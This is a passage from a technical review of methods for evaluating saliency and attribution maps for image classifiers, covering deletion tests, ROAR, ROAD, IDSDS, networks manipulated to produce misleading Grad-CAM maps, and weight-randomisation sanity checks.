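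But the formula that generated the data also added a shared source of noise to all 16 features. A linear model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, and the original model did use them. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features carried no information about the label, but it did not measure whether the model relied on them.

### Information in the shape of the hole

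Retraining also creates a problem, because the network can learn from where the pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the evaluator paints a grey patch over it. The retrained network can then use the position of the patch to answer correctly, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

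This leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels each map had selected. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Schwenke and Atzmueller found a similar leak in simple logical data, which has no objects or outlines. Every method they analysed encoded some information about the class in its scores.

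Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

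The researchers ranked eight attribution methods, none of them class activation maps, and used rank correlations to check whether different versions of the test agreed.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
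| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining no longer made much difference, ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. Leaving out retraining also means that ROAD goes back to testing the original network.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement. Leakage can't explain the improvement in the second row, because a network that isn't retrained can't learn what the holes mean. That improvement probably came from making the images less strange.

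ROAD may work less well for class activation maps than for the methods in this experiment. The top pixels of a class activation map form compact patches, so removing them leaves large holes, and a pixel in the middle of a large hole has no original neighbours. The equations then fill the hole with a smooth smear, which is easier to notice than a scattered pixel filled from its surroundings. It therefore helps to look at a few of the filled images before relying on ROAD scores for these maps.

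### Blurring a map can improve its score

Both ROAR and ROAD respond to the shape of the removed region even when it has nothing to do with the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they revised in 2026, compared two controls on the CUB birds. One removed random single pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

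| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither the scattered pixels nor the rectangle is based on any information about the network, but the rectangle would look like an excellent explanation. A retrained network can learn to use the pixels that remain around the scattered ones, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird. Without retraining, the bias can favour scattered pixels instead, as it seems to have done in *endoExplain*.

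Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across methods, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

Some of the improvements may still be real, because a noisy map may mark the right region but leave gaps that blurring would fill. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information about the right region.

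Only Grad-CAM showed no consistent effect from blurring, presumably because its maps are already coarse and smooth. That probably gives it an advantage over methods that score each pixel. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, InputIBA. When InputIBA's maps were smoothed, the two performed about the same. Comparisons between class activation maps of the same resolution should suffer less from this bias.

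### Fine-tuning on random holes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also train on altered images, but they remove parts at random instead of following a map. They fine-tune a copy of the network once on these images, removing up to a fixed share of each picture. Because the removal is random, the holes carry no information about the class, and they can use the same copy to test every method.

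During the test, the evaluator removes only a random selection of the map's top pixels, and never more than the share of the image removed in fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, the limit is 10%, and the test calls for removing half of the map's top 300 patches. Half would be 150, which is over the limit of 100, so the evaluator removes 100 of the 300 at random, then repeats this with other random selections and averages the results.

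To check the test, the researchers made maps whose correct ranking they knew by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each Grad-CAM map with noise. A good test should rank the maps with less noise higher. The table shows the rank correlation between the test's ranking and the correct one when the most important pixels were removed first, with the signs set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

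| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, giving noisier maps better scores. Plain removal probably did this because noise scatters the holes and makes the image stranger. ROAR's result is harder to explain, because Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours smooth masks, and noise makes a mask less smooth. Mask leakage could be the reason. An intact Grad-CAM map leaves a hole with the object's shape and position, which a new network can learn from, and noise removes that information.

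When the least important pixels were removed first, all four tests ranked the maps perfectly on both datasets. An evaluator who has only a simple test therefore has a reason to run it in this order too.

F-Fidelity got the order only partly right on CIFAR-100. It also tests a fine-tuned copy of the network. The copy is probably much closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but fine-tuning may change which parts of the image the copy uses. An evaluator can partly check for such a change by comparing the two networks' predictions on unaltered images.

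Zheng and colleagues also consider how many pixels to remove. They prove that, for an idealised classifier and a map that orders the pixels correctly, the score rises until the tested region is as large as the most influential group of pixels, and eventually falls as the region grows further. The turning point could show how large an explanation needs to be.

### Separating the order from the replacement

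The remaining option is to keep the original network and choose a better replacement for the removed pixels. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of an image and found that giving each segment its own mean colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all of them. The difference was larger for smaller segments, since a small segment is often close to a single colour already.

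Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, examined how such choices change the ranking of methods. They filled removed segments with the mean colour, a colour from the same image, parts of a random training image, an estimate from the surrounding pixels, or realistic content generated by a diffusion model. With parts of training images, Integrated Gradients, a method based on pixel gradients, ranked best of three methods when the most important segments were removed first and worst when the least important were removed first. With the diffusion model, it ranked worst in the former case and best in the latter.

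They measure how well a network works with a replacement by deleting segments in random order and taking the area under the resulting curve. A large area means that the network still recognises the original class with much of the picture gone. The choice of replacement affected this area most, with a typical variation of 0.188, followed by the number of segments (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the segments (0.037).

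The network matters because training can make a replacement harmless. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. The one trained with a newer procedure, which used heavily altered images, confidently recognised pictures that were mostly covered in the mean colour, while the standard network did not. A person looking at the masked images couldn't have predicted this, so the random curve has to be measured for each network.

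Filling the removed pixels with more realistic content isn't always safer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills them using a generative model. Compared with other replacements, this widened the gap between real maps and a random order by at least 37% on a binary classifier and at least 13% on VGG. On a vision transformer, it did no better than blurring or using the mean colour. A wide gap shows that the test can distinguish maps from chance, but not that it ranks the maps correctly. Realistic content can also introduce evidence for another class, as Blücher and colleagues point out, and that may lower the model's confidence.

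Blücher and colleagues propose running both deletion orders and subtracting one area from the other. They call the result the symmetric relevance gain. A harsh replacement lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. In the dog example, removing the least important regions first gives the same area as insertion, so map A scores 0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39 and map B scores 0.51 − 0.41 = 0.10. Across 40 combinations of replacement, segments and network, this measure ranked the methods consistently.

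Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area can't fix a test in which the first few patches already make the network's output constant. The two curves are then nearly the same for every map, and the differences between methods are mostly noise. A random order should score about zero, which provides a built-in check, and the breast MRI results pass it. With patches removed in the attention step, the random order scores −0.007, compared with 0.301 for Grad-CAM, 0.285 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.166 for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM averaged over the classes scores only 0.053.

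## Comparing maps from different networks

The deletion scores described so far compare methods on a single network. The area under a deletion curve depends on how confident the network is as well as on the map, so these scores can't show which of several networks has more faithful maps, although researchers also use them for this.

Suppose a network answers yes or no using a single logit. Its confidence in "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), and it answers "yes" when the logit is above 0. An evaluator removes a picture in three equal steps, and the logit falls from 4 to 2, then 0, then −2. A second network is identical except that it divides every logit by 2.

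| | Nothing removed | One third | Two thirds | Everything | Area | Area after dividing the curve by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, logit | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | | |
| Original, confidence | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Copy, logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | | |
| Copy, confidence | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.602 | 0.683 |

The copy gives the same answer as the original to every picture. Its Grad-CAM maps are also the same, because halving the logit halves every weight and rescaling the map removes the factor. The pixels are therefore removed in the same order, but the copy gets a smaller area under its curve, which would count as the better result. The two should tie, but dividing each curve by its highest value, as Gomez and colleagues do, reverses the ranking. Recording the logit instead of the confidence doesn't produce a tie either, because the copy's logit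 falls half as far.

### Differences in confidence between real networks

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, is a common way to calibrate a network. Calibrating a network means making its confidence match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) showed how much confidence matters in practice by comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them and tend to be much less confident. On images that both versions of a ResNet-50 classified correctly, average confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary version and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one.

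The adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and the ordinary ones did better on insertion, for every type of attribution method tested. We would expect this if confidence were driving the scores, because lower confidence reduces the area under the curve on both tests, which improves the deletion score but worsens the insertion score. Across ten networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion area was 0.88. AlexNet, whose two versions had the lowest average confidence of the five architectures, came first on deletion and last on both localisation scores.

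Adversarial training changes more than a network's confidence, so these correlations don't prove that confidence explains the whole difference. But Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference in localisation between class activation maps from the two kinds of network. They advise against using deletion and insertion to compare networks whose confidence differs.

One possible correction is to compare each curve with the curve for a random map on the same network, which accounts for how much missing pixels affect that network. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) did this for three networks in *EvalAttAI*, measuring accuracy instead of confidence. Accuracy is a good choice because dividing the logits by 2 doesn't change it. The deletion and insertion tests still disagreed, with Grad-CAM ranking last or second to last on deletion and first on insertion for all three networks.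 The Grad-CAM maps came from the first convolutional layer, so we can't infer much about ordinary Grad-CAM from these rankings.

Calibrating the networks on intact pictures beforehand isn't enough either. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet pictures with parts set to zero. Temperature scaling on intact pictures reduced the largest error for a ResNet-50 from 0.418 to 0.181, but raised it for a vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.306. Fitting a separate temperature for each range of the share removed brought both errors down to about 0.01.

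Decker and colleagues developed this method to improve explanations, but an evaluator could also apply it to deletion curves. Doing so would still not put all networks on the same scale. A perfectly calibrated network's average confidence in its answers equals its accuracy, so the curves of a network that is right 90% of the time start higher, on average, than those of one that is right 70% of the time.

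### Ranking the effects of single patches

Another workaround is to test only the images that each network classifies correctly and most confidently. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, object that these images may not be representative. They propose the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which depends only on the order of the patches' effects:

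1. Divide each training image into 16 equal patches. In half of the images, replace one randomly chosen patch with the mean colour.
2. Fine-tune the network on these images.
3. Delete each patch of a test image in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and record how far the logit falls.
4. Add up the map's values in each patch and compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls.
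5. Average this correlation over all test images.

Suppose there are only four patches, with falls of 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and the map's sums for the same patches are 6, 8, 1 and 2. The map ranks the second patch above the first and the fourth above the third, so the rank correlation is 0.6. Dividing all the logits by 2 halves the falls but doesn't change their order, so the score stays the same.

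Fine-tuning addresses the problem of out-of-distribution images because the test uses only intact images and images with one patch missing, and the fine-tuned network has learned from both.

Unlike ROAR, IDSDS places the holes at random during fine-tuning. As in F-Fidelity, the holes therefore carry no information about the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test every method.

The choice of replacement value had little effect on the results. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random values instead of the mean colour, the two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.99. With a blur, the correlation was 0.96.

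### What the patch score leaves out

IDSDS doesn't measure where a map's values fall within a patch. On a 224 by 224 image, each patch is 56 pixels wide, so a map could peak on the wrong object in the same patch without lowering its score. Smaller patches would help, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the scores barely distinguished them.

Removing one patch at a time also misses joint effects. If an image has two swans in different patches and either one is enough for the network, removing one might lower the logit by 0.1 and removing both might lower it by 3. Both swans would count as unimportant under IDSDS, so a map that highlighted them could get a low score.

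The score also applies to the fine-tuned network, not the original one. Hesse and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed a ResNet-50. Its accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. On average, its confidence in the target class changed by 0.049 and its Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.047.

For comparison, the confidence of the original ResNet-50 differed from that of a VGG-16 by 0.133, and their maps differed by 0.193. This baseline is lenient because two different architectures should differ more than two versions of the same network. Comparing the fine-tuned network with a ResNet-50 trained from another random seed would show more clearly whether fine-tuning had effectively produced a new network. Fine-tuning took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and must be repeated for each network.

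### Which methods and networks score well

Hesse and colleagues tested the methods below on a ResNet-50. The first two columns of scores come from the original network, and the last is IDSDS. Integrated Gradients averages pixel gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and its two versions use different baselines. Higher scores are better in every column, but only the last two columns are on the same scale.

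| Method | Patches removed cumulatively | One patch removed | One patch removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| LayerCAM | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

Grad-CAM scored highest in both tests on the original network, but Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline scored highest after fine-tuning. The lead changed because Grad-CAM's score fell, while the score for Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline hardly changed. The new lead is only 0.019, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline still scored lower than Grad-CAM. The rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so matching the training and test images changed which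 method ranked first but left most of the order the same.

No method that works on ordinary networks scored above 0.255 on the ResNet-50. The built-in maps of two networks designed to be easier to explain scored higher, at 0.314 for B-cos ResNet-50 and 0.797 for BagNet-33. BagNet-33 scores small windows of the image separately and averages the results, so the effect of removing a patch is close to what that patch contributed. Its high score shows that a map can do well on this test, but the test suits networks that treat parts of the image independently. BagNet-33 is less accurate than a ResNet-50, at 68.37% against 76.92% after fine-tuning.

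The design of ordinary networks also affected the scores. Scores fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 layers to 152, and for most methods they were lower on a wider ResNet-50. They were generally higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the score of every method tested, and removing the remaining bias terms as well raised nearly all of them further. A bias term adds the same amount whatever the picture shows, so its contribution can't sensibly be attributed to any pixel.

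Hesse and colleagues found similar effects of depth, batch normalisation and bias terms in VGG networks. They also found that, overall, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores, which they take as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

These findings need to be confirmed with more training runs. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with five random seeds gave almost identical results, but all five runs started from the same pretrained weights. This shows that fine-tuning is stable, but it doesn't show that another ResNet-50 trained from scratch would get the same score. That is worth checking because the nine separately trained networks in *endoExplain* produced widely different maps for the same images.

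### A poor map or a complicated network

A low IDSDS counts against the method that made the map, at least as a way of predicting what happens when one patch disappears. No network is too complicated for any map to do well on this test, because an occlusion map made with the same 16 patches scores 1 on any network by construction. Making that map takes only 17 runs.

A map that scores 1 may still describe the network poorly. In the swan example, each swan gets a value of 0.1, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. No pair of values that add up can describe all three results. If deeper networks combine distant parts of the image in more complicated ways, a single value for each patch will leave out more of what they do.

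An evaluator could test whether the effects of deleting patches add up by deleting pairs of patches as well as single ones. If deleting a pair usually has about the same effect as the two separate deletions combined, a simple map can describe the network well, and a low score mainly reflects a weakness in the method. If the effects rarely add up, even the occlusion map is incomplete. IDSDS alone can't distinguish these cases, so lower scores for deeper networks don't show that a heatmap can't explain those networks.

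Hesse and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM tended to work best on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients worked best on networks with low scores. They suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simpler network, but a more complicated one requires a method that uses all the layers. If so, using Grad-CAM alone would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of network.

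Scores can depend heavily on which method is paired with which network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared four architectures on images of silicon wafer defects. They used Grad-CAM for three of them and Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, for the fourth, a vision transformer. The transformer had by far the best (lowest) deletion area, 0.221, while the other three ranged from 0.432 to 0.544. When they used RISE for all four, the areas ranged only from 0.091 to 0.130.

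The transformer's lead therefore came mostly from the method paired with it. The lead also depended on setting pixels to zero. When the researchers blurred them instead, the transformer fell from first to third. RISE may have had an advantage in the original test because it also sets parts of the image to zero to make its maps.

Using one method for every network didn't always make the scores similar. On photographs of industrial products, Jia and colleagues got areas from 0.656 to 0.938 with RISE. The transformer had the worst area of the four networks with Attention Rollout and the best with RISE. All these areas are calculated from the unadjusted confidences of different networks, so some of the remaining differences may not come from the maps.

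### Networks altered to change their maps

Two networks can give almost the same outputs and still have very different Grad-CAM maps. Two groups of researchers showed this in 2019 by altering networks on purpose.

The small network from the first section shows how such an alteration can work. It had two activation maps with weights 2 and −1, and a logit of 2. Suppose someone adds a third activation map that is 100 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere for every picture, gives it a weight of 1, and subtracts its average, 25, from the logit:

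```
2·A_1 − A_2 = [  8  0 ]      2·A_1 − A_2 + A_3 = [  8    0 ]
              [ −4  4 ]                          [ −4  104 ]

logit = 8/4 = 2              logit = 108/4 − 25 = 2
```

The logit is the same for every picture, but the heatmap's peak moves from the top left to the bottom right. The new activation map never changes, so it provides no evidence about the picture.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, altered a VGG-16 to change its Grad-CAM maps. One altered network produced a map of a smiley face for every image, and its accuracy was 71.594%, compared with 71.592% for the original. Another produced the same maps as the original unless the image contained a particular sticker, in which case the map highlighted the sticker. Its accuracy was the same as the original's, with or without stickers. Checking its maps on photographs without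 the sticker would not have revealed the change.

Comparing a Grad-CAM map made from the logit with one made from the confidence could expose the alteration in the sticker network. This network adds the same small amount to the logits of all classes, which leaves every confidence unchanged. The confidence map depends on differences between the classes' maps, so the added part should cancel out there, apart from rounding errors. The comparison wouldn't necessarily expose the smiley network, whose extra activation map can have a different weight for each class.

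Viering and colleagues had to add parts to the network, which someone inspecting its code could find. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed only the weights. They fine-tuned three networks to classify images as before while producing the maps they wanted. In one experiment, they aimed to move the Grad-CAM highlights to the border of every image:

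| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Maps successfully changed | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |

The researchers chose the threshold for success themselves. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures containing both. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked for most pictures on ResNet-50 but almost never on DenseNet121.

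An altered network can have similar accuracy to the original but rely on different parts of the image. Heo and colleagues checked whether this had happened in one DenseNet121, which they had altered so that its map would hide the pixels highlighted most in the original network's map. Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's map affected both networks almost identically. Removing them in the order given by the altered network's own map had less effect than removing them at random.

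This suggests that the altered network still used the old regions and that its new map was wrong. The close match between the two networks is better evidence than the comparison with random removal, which can do extra damage by scattering holes across the picture. The researchers report this check for only one of their altered networks, so in some of the others, the regions used may have changed along with the maps.

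These experiments matter most when someone else supplies the network. A developer who wants to hide that a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray could train it to produce maps that highlight the lungs. A good localisation score would be no evidence that the classifier is safe to use. Deletion tests could still reveal the problem, since removing the lungs would have less effect than the map implied.

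The experiments don't show that Grad-CAM usually fails on networks that nobody has tampered with. Viering and colleagues say the method isn't "broken", though they add that ordinary training might produce such a failure by accident. They also argue that Grad-CAM violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with identical outputs for every input must have identical explanations.

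Whether that principle is desirable depends on the map's purpose. If the map should show how changes to the picture affect the output, networks with identical outputs should have identical maps. If it should show how a network works inside, two networks that reach the same output in different ways can have different maps that are both correct. The smiley map is wrong for either purpose, because it highlights something that plays no part in telling one picture from another.

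## Randomising the network's weights

Viering et al. and Heo et al. changed a network's maps while leaving its answers almost unchanged. The opposite failure is a map that stays the same after someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) proposed two tests for this failure.

In the first test, an evaluator makes a map with the trained network, replaces the final layer's weights with random numbers, and makes the map again for the same image and class. The evaluator then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights are left. In a variant, the evaluator randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on those weights.

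For the second test, the evaluator shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on the shuffled labels. Large networks can memorise wrong labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it reproduced more than 95% of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

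The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the maps' values
- the rank correlation of their absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps window by window
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each map

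### Which methods passed

For ordinary photographs, the researchers used an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes).

Plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Randomising the weights hardly changed either method's maps on any of the networks. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray for a trained Inception v4 and one with completely random weights.

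Integrated Gradients passes or fails this test depending on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the map's values. With several blocks of weights randomised, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 were among the least changed, along with those of the two methods that failed. The formula for SSIM, given below, may explain why.

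### Maps that copy the image

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Anyone who expects the network to have relied on the bird in an image will see an outline of that bird as a good explanation of the label "bird".

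A very small network shows how this can happen. It has one filter, followed by ReLU, and its output is the sum of the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on where the filter fired nearby. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, and slides along a row that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
brightness      1   1   1   1   5   5   5   5
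filter fires    0   0   0   1   1   0   0   0
gradient        0   0  −1  −1   1   1   0   0
```

The gradient marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

Some methods also multiply the gradient by the image. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and the map takes the shape of the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Integrated Gradients and several related methods were sensitive to random weights when this multiplication was left out.

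Class activation maps are too coarse to trace edges and aren't multiplied by the image's pixels, but they are built from activation maps, which can pick out an object before any training. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) used the activation maps of an untrained ResNet-50 to locate objects. It conjectures that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU is more likely to set their activations to zero as the signal passes through the layers. The original CAM located objects much less well on untrained networks, because it also relies on the trained weights of the final layer.

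Eigen-CAM doesn't use the final layer, so randomising only that layer can't change its map. Testing Eigen-CAM requires randomising the convolutional layers too.

### A wrong map that passes

The weight test changes only the network's weights and keeps the image, class, method and architecture fixed. It therefore shows whether the map depends on what the network learned, but not whether the map is correct.

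Suppose someone makes a Grad-CAM map and flips it left to right. In the small network from the first section, this moves the peak from the top left cell, which contributed most to the logit, to the top right cell, which contributed nothing:

```
                      Grad-CAM           Flipped Grad-CAM
trained weights     [ 1.00  0.00 ]       [ 0.00  1.00 ]
(2 and −1)          [ 0.00  0.50 ]       [ 0.50  0.00 ]

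random weights      [ 0.50  0.63 ]       [ 0.63  0.50 ]
(0.5 and 1)         [ 1.00  0.25 ]       [ 0.25  1.00 ]
```

The rank correlation between the trained and random maps is −0.74 for Grad-CAM and for its flipped version, because flipping moves the cells of both maps in the same way. The flipped map is wrong, but it depends on the weights exactly as much as Grad-CAM does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

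A low similarity doesn't prove that the map depends on the weights. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would produce dissimilar maps without using the network. Evaluators can rule this out by making the map twice with the trained network and checking that the two maps match.

### When the task hides the difference

A high similarity between the trained and random networks' maps can also mislead. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a map for a random network may highlight it, just as a correct map for a trained network does. The two maps are then similar because of the task, even if the method is sound. Many ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, could have the same effect.

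Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, using a causal graph. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the evaluator uses, so it affects the maps by two routes. Their remedy is to compare the networks over several tasks. If `S(x; M_t)` is the map of image `x` for a network trained on task `t`, and `M'` is the random network, the effect of training on the map is

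`Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M')] · P(t | x)`

where `P(t | x)` is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 experiments correspond to using only the natural task for each image.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from a random one's:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
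- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph in the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to learn to ignore the other one. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77%.

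They tested plain gradients and guided backpropagation. On the half digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. With the added shapes, both methods highlighted whichever object determined the label. With the pairs, the methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but they highlighted both photographs for a random network and for a ResNet-18 that hadn't learned the new task.

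The paper presents these results as example images, without similarity scores. They show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but on ordinary photographs a user might still see the same map for a trained network and one with randomised weights. Yona and Greenfeld concede that their version of the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods passed it.

The problem could also affect Grad-CAM, which wasn't tested, because activation maps from a random network can already highlight the object. A test of Grad-CAM would be more informative if it used pictures with two objects, only one of which matters for the label.

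### Noise, layer order and similarity measures

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the weight test disagreed with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 most highlighted patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the layers, did much better on the occlusion test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than both in the weight test.

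Part of the reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. One factor in SSIM, for two maps A and B within a small window, is

`(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)`

where `σ_A²` and `σ_B²` are the variances of the maps' values, `σ_AB` is their covariance and `C` is a small constant. Noise has a covariance of about zero with anything. If both variances are 0.04 and `C` is 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01, which counts as an excellent result in the weight test. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

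The same formula probably explains Grad-CAM's high SSIM. Where both maps are blank, both variances and the covariance are zero, so the factor is `C/C`, or 1. After ReLU, a class activation map can have large blank areas, and two maps can share many of them even if they peak in different places.

The order of randomisation also matters, because when the top layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same parts of the image. Binder and colleagues prove that large activations will probably continue to dominate. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one are at least ten times as large, random weights give the group with smaller activations the greater positive influence on the next layer at most about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure.

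Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank methods that pass.

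Measures of how much a map has changed can disagree widely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a vision transformer's built-in maps before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1.

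*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the reverse pattern for its own method, SplitLRP. After randomising the last three layers of a VGG16, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. An evaluator who reported only SSIM would have concluded that the maps had changed, although the pixels were ranked in almost the same order.

### Repaired versions of the test

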